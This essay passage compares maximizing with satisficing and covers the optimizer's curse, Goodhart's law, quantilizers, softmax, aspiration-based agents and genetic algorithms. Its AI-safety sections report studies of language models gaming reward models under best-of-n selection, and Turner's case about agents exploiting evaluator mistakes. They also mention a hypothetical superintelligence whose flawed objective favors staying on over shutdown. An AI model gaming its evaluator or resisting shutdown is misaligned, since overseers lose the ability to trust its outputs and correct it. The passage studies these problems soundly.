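Tenenbaum concludes that we must judge Mary's choices both one at a time and over the whole period. At each moment, she is allowed to sing or run, even though she would rather sing, but over the whole period she must run often enough. There may be no exact point at which one more second of singing would ruin her training, and so no maximum amount of singing for her to aim at. She can only sing enough and train enough. Thinking faster would not help, because the difficulty comes from the goals themselves.

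A maximizer could reply that small losses add up. Suppose 3,000 minutes of singing would leave Mary unable to run the race. If she values the race more than all that singing, some of those minutes must take away more value than they add, even if she can't tell which. But this argument depends on Mary having a definite value for every mixture of singing and training, and Tenenbaum denies that a rational person needs one. An interviewer could get exact figures from her by asking enough hypothetical questions, but Tenenbaum sees no reason to think her answers would reflect anything important about her.

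If Tenenbaum is right, satisficing is sometimes the correct standard even for an agent with unlimited computing power. But his argument does little to justify satisficing by the fourth house seller, because that seller has two exact prices and can choose between them in a moment.

### Whether everything can count as optimizing

*We Are Optimizers* argues that apparent cases of satisficing are actually cases of optimizing. One of its examples comes from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she was offered a trip to Rome. She thought she would be happier in Rome but was content to stay. The paper supposes that she has seven days left, that a day is worth 12 points in Rome and 10 on the Riviera, and that the journey takes one day and costs 2 points in hassle. Going to Rome is then worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 points and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, so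 staying is one of the two best options.

We can treat Tenenbaum's shoes in the same way. If another afternoon of shopping would gain 6 points from better shoes but lose 8 from missing coffee with a friend, the shopper should stop. This is a real explanation if the shopper cared about the coffee all along, because it predicts that the shopper would keep looking if the friend canceled. If the shopper went home anyway, and we then added 7 points for the pleasure of being finished, the explanation would fit whatever the shopper did. It would be no more informative than the function, described earlier, that gives 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else.

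*We Are Optimizers* sometimes stretches the word this far. In one example, a traveler chooses between Paris, which will be worth 4 to 6 points, and less familiar cities worth 2 to 9. The paper counts choosing Paris as optimizing because its worst result is better. But a traveler who chose Dubai could say that its best result is better than that of Paris. The paper considers choosing by the best result less likely to turn out well, but both travelers have maximized something.

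The paper also claims that when no option is best, any good-enough option is "optimific". In an endless series of offers for a house, each 20% higher than the last, every offer has a better one after it, so the paper treats them all as equally good places to stop. But if the first offer is $100,000, the tenth is about $516,000, and a seller who could have either would prefer the tenth.

The argument is stronger against someone in Moe's position. If Moe has a reason to take the fourth offer, such as friendship with the buyer, that reason adds to the offer's value. If it makes up the difference in price, the fourth offer is at least as good as the fifth, and Moe is optimizing. Tucker would object that a reason can affect which choice is right without making its result better. A promise to the fourth buyer may oblige Moe to keep his word even if selling to the fifth would do more good. But the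 promise is still a countervailing consideration, so neither side has given Moe a reason to take less when only the price matters.

### Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Schwartz and colleagues defend a different kind of settling, *robust satisficing*, for cases where an agent can't put meaningful probabilities on what might go wrong. The agent first decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that would still achieve it under the widest range of errors in the agent's estimates.

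Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between Brown, which has three suitable biologists, and Swarthmore, which has one. If one biologist left, the student could still study the subject at Brown but not at Swarthmore, so Brown is the more robust choice. They say that this comparison doesn't require knowing the probability of anyone leaving.

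The rule can disagree with expected value. Suppose a saver needs $1 million to retire and can choose between two funds. The best estimate is that the growth fund will pay $1.6 million and the steady fund $1.3 million. The saver doesn't know how wrong these estimates are, but thinks that any given level of error would affect the growth fund four times as much. At error level `h`, the worst results are:

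```
growth fund:  $1.6 million − h × $400,000
steady fund:  $1.3 million − h × $100,000
```

The growth fund still pays at least $1 million at error levels up to 1.5, and the steady fund does so at levels up to 3. An agent that uses robust satisficing therefore picks the steady fund. If errors in either direction are equally likely, the expected payments equal the estimates, and an agent that maximizes expected money picks the growth fund.

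| Amount needed | Largest error the growth fund can absorb | Largest error the steady fund can absorb | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.5 | 3 | Steady |
| $1.2 million | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| $1.25 million | 0.875 | 0.5 | Growth |

The choice depends on how much the saver needs and on the relative size of the errors. If each level of error reduced the growth fund by only $150,000, that fund could absorb an error of 4 and would be the robust choice even for someone who needed $1 million. The saver therefore needs some idea of which estimate is less reliable, but doesn't need probabilities.

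An obvious objection is that this is maximizing again, with robustness as the quantity maximized:

```
robustness(a) = largest h at which the worst result of a is still good enough
choice        = argmax robustness(a),   over all a in A
```

Schwartz and colleagues concede that the agent is still maximizing its confidence in a good-enough result. But they argue that confidence is not part of the result, since a saver can deposit cash in a bank but not confidence. If someone added robustness to the utility function, Schwartz and colleagues would ask how wrong the new function might be and look for a choice that is robust to those errors too.

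*We Are Optimizers* reports a proof by Moshe Sniedovich that robust satisficing is a form of minimax, a rule that compares worst cases. Schwartz and colleagues call the two rules cousins, and say that robust satisficing aims for a good-enough result under many conditions instead of the best result under the worst conditions. Both descriptions can be right, as the funds show. The formula does look for the worst result at each level of error. But if the saver needs $1.25 million, robust satisficing picks the growth fund. A rule that compared the worst payments at an error level of 4 would pick the steady fund, which would pay $900,000 when the growth fund paid nothing.

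Robust satisficing thus gives an agent a reason to accept a lower estimate when the estimates may be wrong, but not when the agent knows the results. If the two funds were certain to pay $1.6 million and $1.3 million, both would meet the $1 million requirement, so they would tie under the rule. Schwartz and colleagues propose the rule mainly for severe uncertainty. They think it may also be right in some cases where probabilities can be specified, such as a choice among excellent colleges that are likely to turn out about equally well. The two funds, however, differ by $300,000, and a saver who accepted the tie would still need to explain why it was rational to give up that money.

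## When maximizing a flawed objective gives worse results

A saver who picks the fund with the higher estimate may be disappointed even if neither estimate is biased. Random errors tend to cancel out across all the options, but the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, because overestimation helps an option come first. If the errors are largest among the highest-scoring options, searching harder can make the result worse.

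### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm compares ten delivery routes that are all worth exactly 0, and its estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 1.54, so if the firm takes the top route, it will overestimate that route's value by 1.54 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

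| Options, all worth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest estimate | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds whatever the options' true values, as long as each estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim compares the option the agent chooses with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because the agent picks the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is right or too high on average.

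The effect is weaker when the options differ a lot. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the effect look less than half as strong in the first case.

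Errors also matter less when the options share them. Suppose two routes are worth the same, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is 0.5 points too high on average. If both errors come from the same guess about fuel prices, the estimates are always too high or too low together, and the error averages zero whichever route is chosen.

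Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic forecast, not a bad decision. He considers an agent that will face one of many situations and must choose between two options in each. If a firm has two equally good routes in each of 100 towns, it may choose as well as anyone could in every town. But if it adds up the higher estimates, it will forecast a total gain of 56 points, and the actual gain will be zero.

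### What a correct prior fixes

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how much such options are usually worth. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the calculation is:

```
corrected estimate = m + k × (estimate − m)
k = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)
```

Here `m` is the average true value of such options. Suppose the ten routes' true values now vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. Then `k` is 1/2, so the firm should halve every estimate. The highest of the ten raw estimates averages 2.18, and the route it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average. A firm that halves its estimates expects 1.09, so on average it is not disappointed.

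Halving all the estimates leaves their order unchanged, so the firm picks the same route. It was still right to choose the argmax, even though it misjudged what result to expect.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on this remedy, described ten boxes of gold coins. The first has a reliable label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by about 20 coins in either direction, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. An agent that trusts the labels takes the box marked 60, but the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so the agent gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

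An agent that doesn't know this can still do better with a suitable prior. If it believes that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, it should expect about 49 coins in the box marked 60 and take the box marked 50 instead. If it believes the standard deviation is 10, it should expect about 54 and take the box marked 60. In both cases it chooses the argmax of its corrected estimates, which depends on the prior.

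Ben-Haim, who also helped develop robust satisficing, asks where the agent would get these probabilities. A firm that has chosen hundreds of routes can get them by comparing its old estimates with the results, but a firm facing a new kind of decision has to guess. If it assumes that true values vary more than they do, it will correct too little and still be disappointed. Another commenter on the essay suggests spending any remaining effort checking the options that look best, since those are most likely to be overestimated.

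### Goodhart's law

Repeated measurement reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the stated objective measures the wrong thing. A designer who can't write down the whole intended goal may choose a measure that usually correlates with it. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot wants parcels to arrive intact but scores the robot on the number it delivers. Working faster raises the robot's score but also breaks more parcels.

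| Parcels delivered per hour (stated objective) | Share broken | Parcels delivered intact per hour (intended goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 9.7 |
| 20 | 11% | 17.8 |
| 30 | 25% | 22.5 |
| 40 | 44% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 69% | 15.3 |
| 60 | 100% | 0 |

A designer who watched robots make 10 to 30 deliveries an hour would see the two measures rise together. But the argmax of the stated objective is 60 deliveries an hour, where every parcel breaks. A robot too slow to exceed 35 deliveries an hour would do much better by the designer's own standard.

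This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once someone makes it a target. The optimizer's curse arises even when errors are random, whereas here the error depends on the option and is largest for the one the maximizer chooses. A correct prior would still help in principle, because it would account for breakages at high speed. But the designer would have to suspect that risk, and records from slow robots contain little evidence of it.

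### Choosing the best of many answers

Researchers can test Goodhart's law on language models by controlling the amount of search. In best-of-n, the model writes `n` answers to a question, a second program called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The score is the stated objective, and the intended goal is a good answer.

In experiments published in 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they searched harder for answers that the imitations scored highly, the original model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell.

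For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers are worthless but score higher than all the others. The quality of any other answer is the fraction of the remaining answers it outscores, so an answer that outscores half of them has a quality of about 0.5.

| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one is worthless but top-scoring | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
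| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The middle column uses the same formula that showed random sampling to be a good way to find an option in the top 1%. But here the user should avoid the top 1% by score.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n, average quality can change direction at most once as `n` grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but their theorem allows quality to keep rising if the reward model is good enough.

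This makes the best value of `n`, which they call the hacking threshold, easier to find. In the example it is about 10. Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs some answers whose true quality is known. A designer who can judge only ordinary answers might have too few examples of worthless ones to find the peak.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall on questions with right and wrong answers. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, write up to 512 answers to each question from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks). They also tested a remedy, in which they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they used the size of its error to set a penalty,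 which they subtracted from the reward model's score.

The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| How the answer is chosen | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
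| Most familiar, ignoring the score | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On the mixed reasoning tasks, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers almost never gave a correct one. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on all three sets, but on the last two, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining its score with the penalty. The second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems, so its success on other questions is encouraging for the method. That success also suggests that the reward model was already a poor guide to those questions.

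These results are strong evidence that best-of-n can make answers worse, though the exact numbers may differ for larger models or better reward models. A penalty for unfamiliarity may also count against excellent answers that are unusual. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier remedy, which kept the chosen answers close to the model's usual ones and so made unusual answers less likely to be chosen, whether they were good or bad.

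### Turner's case against searching all plans

Choosing among 512 answers is a small search compared with considering every possible plan. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 plans, and some may score highly only because they exploit a mistake in the evaluation. An agent that takes the argmax over all plans will choose one of these whenever it scores highest. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that nobody should design agents to do this, or even treat it as an ideal to approximate.

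He illustrated this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard. The two behave alike until the second child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. That child then works less and spends more time near the teacher. A much cleverer child of the second kind might discover that the mother would rate some meaningless scribble on a blackboard at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, whereas a child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a scribble.

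Turner objected to only some uses of argmax. If an objective gives 1 to a single plan the designer already approves of and 0 to every other plan, there is no mistake to exploit. He was concerned with goals, such as making a huge number of diamonds, that require plans the designer could not have written. He also thought someone comparing three research projects would rarely be hurt much by overestimating one.

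He proposed instead building an agent that cares about diamonds, not about how highly an evaluator rates its plans. It might still rate a few plans and choose the best. But it would avoid lines of thought that seemed likely to corrupt its judgment, because following them would lead to fewer diamonds.

One commenter asked whether this agent would still be maximizing over the plans it had not ruled out. The commenter added that people already limit their search this way, yet they still invent crazy ideologies and fall for them. Turner replied that the size of the risk matters, and that people usually consider only a few plans. The commenter answered that an AI system as capable as human society might have to search as widely as a society does, and so might come across just as many dangerous ideas.

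I think both points are right. Best-of-10 and best-of-500 each take an argmax over the answers they consider, but in the example above best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 10% of the time and best-of-500 almost always does. How many options they consider and where those options come from matter much more than the fact that both maximize. But this means Turner's agent is safer only as long as its search stays small or its ideas come from a reliable source. He said he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without its risks.

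One commenter argued that an AI system that doesn't maximize would lose a fair competition with one that does, so it would be better to make argmax safe. Turner thought the maximizer would lose, because it has to waste effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Another commenter pointed out that if searching for high-scoring plans works, some people will build systems that do it, and telling them not to won't be enough.

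The best-of-n results give Turner limited support. When the evaluator was fixed, the system that searched most gave worse answers than one that searched less. But a competitor could improve its evaluator as well as its search. A competition may also reward the stated objective even if it is flawed. For example, if a city pays per delivery, the robot that breaks 60 parcels an hour will win the contract despite the damage.

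Another reply compared the problem to charitable funding. Funders read many proposals, some of them written to exploit the funders' weaknesses, and they respond by examining proposals more carefully rather than concluding that grant-making is hopeless. Turner agreed that funders should protect themselves against such applicants, who already exist, but said a designer starting from scratch should not build one part of a system to fool another. Someone else suggested using many evaluators and choosing plans they all rate highly. That would make the evaluators harder to fool, but Turner objected that the agent would still be trying to fool them.

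### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A *quantilizer*, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits the search by choosing at random among fairly good plans. It starts with a distribution that the designer trusts, such as the plans that experienced couriers would make. It ranks these plans by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction `q`, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the couriers would choose it. This gives a guarantee:

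```
expected harm of the quantilizer  ≤  (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution
```

With `q` at 10%, the quantilizer never chooses a plan more than ten times as often as the couriers would. If one in 1,000 of the couriers' plans leads to a serious accident, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 100, which it reaches if all of those plans are in the top 10%. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful and can't measure the harm, as long as the harm is never negative.

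In the example with worthless answers, the trusted distribution could be the language model's ordinary output. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of that output gets a worthless answer 10% of the time, and its average quality is 0.85, slightly better than the 0.81 from best-of-10. If it samples from the top 2%, half of the answers are worthless and the average falls to 0.49. If it samples from the top 1%, all of them are worthless.

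The guarantee therefore depends on the trusted distribution and the choice of `q`, and Turner asked how a designer would choose either. One answer is to use a distribution that imitates human plans and set `q` according to how accurately the stated objective scores them. When the objective is unreliable, the quantilizer stays close to what people would do. But staying close to human plans limits what it can achieve. If people would come up with a brilliant plan only once in a million attempts, the agent needs a `q` of about one in a million to have a good chance of choosing it. The guarantee would then allow harms to become a million times more likely, so an accident that happens in one plan out of 1,000 could become certain.

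Harm can also build up over a series of choices. An agent that separately takes a top-10% action at each of three steps may follow some sequences 1,000 times as often as the couriers would. Sampling whole plans avoids this, but there are far more plans than single actions to consider.

### Spreading choice with softmax

Softmax gives every option some chance, with higher chances for higher scores:

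```
P(option i) = exp(s_i / T) / sum of exp(s_j / T) over all options j
```

Here `s_i` is the score of option `i`, and `T` is the temperature, which the designer sets. At a very high temperature, all options are about equally likely, and as the temperature approaches zero, softmax approaches argmax. If two options score 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1, the agent picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time.

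Gavin and Jan recommend this approach to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. They compare it to choosing restaurants. Someone using argmax always eats at the current favorite, while someone using softmax might go there 70% of the time, to the second-best 20% of the time, and elsewhere on other days. The softmax user gradually lowers the temperature as they learn more. In a large group, spreading out also keeps everyone from crowding into one cause, or all switching whenever two close estimates change places.

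Gavin and Jan admit that argmax can lead to the same advice if the group uses it to choose among ways of dividing its members across causes, instead of to choose a single cause. If the tenth researcher on one problem would add less than the first on another, the best division already splits researchers between the two. Their strongest examples therefore show that people often apply argmax to the wrong set of options. Russell and Subramanian made a similar change when they compared whole programs instead of single actions.

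Softmax gives little protection against a flawed objective when one option scores far above another. With scores of 0 and 10 and a temperature of 1, the agent picks the higher-scoring option more than 99.99% of the time. When a commenter on Turner's post suggested replacing argmax with softmax, another gave the example of a superintelligent system whose flawed objective scores staying on vastly higher than shutting down. Softmax would give almost the same result as argmax in that case. Raising the temperature would help, but it also makes the agent choose bad options more often. Even at a temperature of 1, if one option scores 10 and a million others score 0, the agent picks the best only about 2% of the time.

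The temperature also depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10, although the original and multiplied scores are equivalent under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

A designer can combine softmax with a trusted distribution by multiplying each option's usual probability by `exp(s / T)` and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Khalaf and colleagues explain that this solves a maximization problem of its own:

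```
maximize  (average score) − T × (divergence from the trusted distribution)
```

The divergence measures how far the agent's choices depart from the trusted ones. The agent is therefore still a maximizer, but it maximizes over *distributions*, with a penalty for unusual behavior. Another commenter on Turner's post illustrated why this matters with the example of requesting a long essay praising a company. Sampling from a language model would probably give a reasonable essay, while searching for the single highest-scoring text might produce little but the word "good" repeated.

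Calculating the combined distribution exactly is impractical for a language model, because it requires a sum over every possible text. Khalaf and colleagues discuss a substitute called soft best-of-n, which draws `n` answers and picks one at random, using a softmax of their scores as the probabilities. Lowering the temperature moves the method from a uniformly random pick toward ordinary best-of-n. Soft best-of-n can reduce the damage from a flawed reward model, but the designer must set both `n` and the temperature.

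### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize, gives the agent a target instead. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a stated value, called its aspiration. Ordinary satisficing asks only for at least a certain amount. A robot told to make at least 30 deliveries an hour could still make 60, but a robot whose target is exactly 30 has no reason to.

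In one of the project's examples, an agent is sent to buy apples, which the market sells in packs of three. The agent is certain to arrive before the market closes if it walks, but has a two-thirds chance if it takes public transportation. It can buy one pack or two, so public transportation gives an expected total of between two and four apples. Suppose the agent takes public transportation with a target of three, halfway between these limits. If it reaches the market in time, it sets a new target of 4.5, halfway between the three and six apples it can buy there, and tosses a coin to decide whether to buy a second pack. Its expected total for the whole trip is two-thirds of 4.5, or three.

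SatisfIA proves that if the agent's model of the world is correct, the agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest expected totals available. It could do this by following the policy with the highest expected total with some probability and the one with the lowest the rest of the time. But this method can be dangerous. An agent whose target is the Earth's average temperature before industrialization could make the expected temperature exactly right by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

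The delivery robot could do something similar by making 60 deliveries an hour half the time and none the other half. It would average 30 an hour, as instructed, but break every parcel. If it made a steady 30 an hour, 22.5 parcels an hour would arrive intact.

To avoid such extremes, SatisfIA's algorithm looks for intermediate actions. At each step, it picks one action with an expected total at or below the target and another with an expected total at or above it, then randomizes between them so that the overall expected total equals the target. Many policies usually meet the same target, whereas very few maximize a score. The designer can use this freedom to favor policies that vary less or change the world less. The agent's safety then depends largely on these preferences, so they have to rule out the harmful ways of meeting the target.

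SatisfIA also assumes that designers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the agent learns about the world. A single neural network that learns both together would not meet this condition. The designer must also choose the target. At a target of 55 deliveries an hour, fewer than nine parcels would stay intact even if the robot worked at a perfectly steady pace.

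## Genetic algorithms and other evolutionary search

Quantilizers and aspiration targets deliberately limit a search. More often, a search misses the best option because there are too many options to check and no exact method fits the problem. A popular heuristic for such cases is the genetic algorithm, which is inspired by biology. It keeps a population of candidate options, gives those with higher scores more chances to reproduce, and makes new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. The computer scientist John Holland developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s. It belongs to a wider family called evolutionary search, which includes newer methods that rewrite whole computer programs.

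### One generation, step by step

Suppose a courier has six parcels and a van that can carry 10 kg.

| Parcel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 kg | 4 kg | 3 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg | 1 kg |
| Fee | $10 | $7 | $6 | $5 | $3 | $1 |

We can write any load as a string of six bits, with a 1 for each parcel in the van and a 0 for each one left behind. The string 100100 means parcels A and D. The stated objective is the total fee, or zero if the load is too heavy. The algorithm starts with a few random strings and scores them.

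| String | Parcels | Weight | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100100 | A, D | 8 kg | 15 | 39% |
| 011000 | B, C | 7 kg | 13 | 34% |
| 001011 | C, E, F | 6 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 110100 | A, B, D | 12 kg | 0 | 0% |

It then makes a new generation in three steps:

1. Selection. The algorithm draws pairs of parents at random, in proportion to their scores. Suppose it pairs 100100 with 001011, and then 100100 with 011000.
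2. Crossover. It cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the ends. With a cut after the third bit, the first pair produces 100011 and 001100, and the second produces 100000 and 011100.
3. Mutation. It flips each bit with a small probability, here 1 in 12, so about two of the 24 bits change. Suppose 001100 becomes 001101 and 100000 becomes 101000.

The four children replace their parents.

| String | Parcels | Weight | Score |
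|---|---|---|---|
| 100011 | A, E, F | 8 kg | 14 |
| 001101 | C, D, F | 7 kg | 12 |
| 101000 | A, C | 8 kg | 16 |
| 011100 | B, C, D | 10 kg | 18 |

The average score has risen from 9.5 to 15, and the highest from 15 to 18. The load worth $18 combines parcel D from one parent with parcels B and C from the other.

The best load is A, C and E, which earns $19. Its string, 101010, is one flip away from 101000, so a later generation may well find it. But the genetic algorithm cannot show that this load is the best, because it uses the stated objective only to compare the candidates it has. When time runs out, it returns the best one it has found. Proving that no load is better takes a separate argument, such as the earlier one about loading part of a parcel. Parcels A and C leave 2 kg free, and filling that space with half of parcel B would bring the total to $19.50, so no load of whole parcels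 can earn more than $19.

A genetic algorithm can also lose good material. If selection had passed over 001011, no parent would have contained parcels E or F, and only mutation could have brought them back. In small populations the strings often become nearly identical after a few generations, and crossover between identical parents changes nothing. Many versions therefore copy the best string unchanged into the next generation and take steps to keep the rest varied.

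Six parcels don't require a genetic algorithm, because the full loop has only 64 loads to check. Dynamic programming can handle 60 parcels if the weights are whole numbers of modest size and the fees simply add up. Suppose instead that the courier's earnings come from a traffic simulation in which each parcel changes the route, and therefore the delay to all the others. The best way to fill the last 2 kg then depends on everything already in the van, so dynamic programming can no longer use its table. A genetic algorithm still works, because it needs only a way to write options as strings and a program that returns a score. Crossover is useful here if part of a good load tends to be good in other loads too, but if the value of each part depends entirely on the rest, crossover is little better than a very large mutation.

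### The no-free-lunch theorem

That condition on crossover is an example of a general fact. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options. They compared methods by the scores found after a given number of evaluations, not counting repeat evaluations of the same option.

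Suppose, for example, that there are three options and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible score tables. An agent that looks at two options fails to find a 1 only when both score 0, which happens in two of the eight tables. This is true whatever order the agent uses, even if it picks the second option after seeing the first score, because across all eight tables the first score carries no information about the others. By the same reasoning, a search that moves toward higher scores does no better, averaged over all possible tables, than one that moves toward lower scores.

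Some search methods work better than others in practice. The average gives equal weight to every table, and almost all tables over a large set of options are noise, but real problems usually have structure. For example, adding parcel F to a load that has room for it changes the score by $1. Similar loads therefore tend to have similar scores, so a search can use the scores of loads it has tried to choose which to try next.

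Suppose the courier knows that scores never fall from left to right. Only four of the eight tables remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. An agent that looks at the right-hand option first finds a 1 immediately in three of these tables, compared with one if it starts on the left. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001), in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length*, showed that methods tie exactly when every reshuffling of the scores among the options produces another problem in the set. That condition fails here because reshuffling 001 can give 100, which the courier has ruled out.

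The theorem rules out the claim that genetic algorithms are good at search in general. Anyone who recommends one has to name a feature of the problem that selection and crossover can use.

### The Royal Road

Holland proposed that good solutions consist of short building blocks. Selection spreads the strings that contain a good block, and crossover combines blocks from different strings. Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a family of problems to demonstrate this, and called them Royal Roads because they expected the problems to give a genetic algorithm an easy path.

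In the simplest version, each option is a string of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones earns 8 points, so the maximum score is 64. Any other block earns nothing, even if it has seven ones.

*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994) compares a genetic algorithm with a population of 128 to three kinds of hill climbing, using 200 runs of each method. Hill climbing keeps a single string and tries to improve it.

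| Method | Average evaluations to reach the maximum |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Two other hill climbers, which tested neighboring strings systematically | Did not reach it within 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the new string if it scores at least as high as the old one. Accepting ties is essential, because most flips leave the score unchanged. The bits in an unfinished block drift until all eight are ones. After that, the algorithm rejects any flip that would break the block, because the flip would lower the score.

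Mitchell and her colleagues attributed the genetic algorithm's slowness to what they called hitchhiking. Suppose a string completes its first block while its third block is mostly zeros. Its higher score gives it many offspring, which inherit the zeros along with the completed block. Soon most of the population has the same poor third block and has lost the useful variety there. Forrest and Mitchell had earlier tried a version with extra points for completing neighboring blocks together. The extra points should have guided the search better, but the genetic algorithm took longer.

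They also worked out how fast an ideal version could be. Imagine an algorithm that draws a fresh random block in all eight positions at every step and saves each completed one. A random block is all ones once in 256 attempts, and the average wait until all eight are complete is:

```
256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8)  =  696 evaluations (approximately)
```

The ideal algorithm is about nine times faster than the hill climber because it works on all eight blocks at once. It isn't practical, since it has to know where the blocks are. To imitate it, a genetic algorithm would have to keep its samples independent and preserve good blocks without copying everything next to them.

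The Royal Road also suits random-mutation hill climbing unusually well, because the climber never needs to accept a lower score, so the experiment doesn't show that hill climbing is better in general. But the result is a good reason to compare a method with a simple alternative on the same problem, even when there is a plausible argument that the method should work.

### When the score points the wrong way

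On many problems, the path to the best option passes through worse ones. For example, a block of three bits might score 2 if it has no ones, 1 if it has one, 0 if it has two, and 3 if it has three. The best block is 111, but changing a zero to a one in 000 or 001 lowers the score.

A random-mutation hill climber that starts from a random three-bit block ends at 111 a quarter of the time. Otherwise it ends at 000, where flipping any one bit lowers the fitness. With ten such blocks in a row, it reaches 111 in all of them less than once in a million attempts. A population can do better if different strings solve different blocks and crossover cuts between blocks, but the designer may not know where the blocks begin and end.

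Researchers call such an objective *deceptive*. The right option has the top score, unlike in the example of the robot that broke 60 parcels an hour, where the top-scoring option was itself bad. A designer who could list every block would therefore choose correctly. The scores are misleading only for a search that has to reach the right option by small steps.

### Rewarding novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested the radical response of no longer rewarding progress toward the goal. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. In one version, networks scored higher the smaller the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the exit. This measure is deceptive in the harder maze because a dead end lies close to the exit and the real route first leads away from the exit.

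In the other version, called novelty search, a network scored higher the farther its robot finished from where other robots had finished. The program compared each finishing point with its nearest neighbors in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots. A robot that reached the dead end after hundreds of others scored low, while one that found an empty corner scored high. The experimenters used the exit only to recognize success, so the distance to it had no effect on selection.

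| What selection rewarded | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than choosing parents at random. In the easier maze, both rewarding closeness and novelty search succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

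When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. Robots could now wander into endless open space, where every finishing point was new. Novelty search had worked before because the walls left few places to go, so a search for new places soon had to reach the exit.

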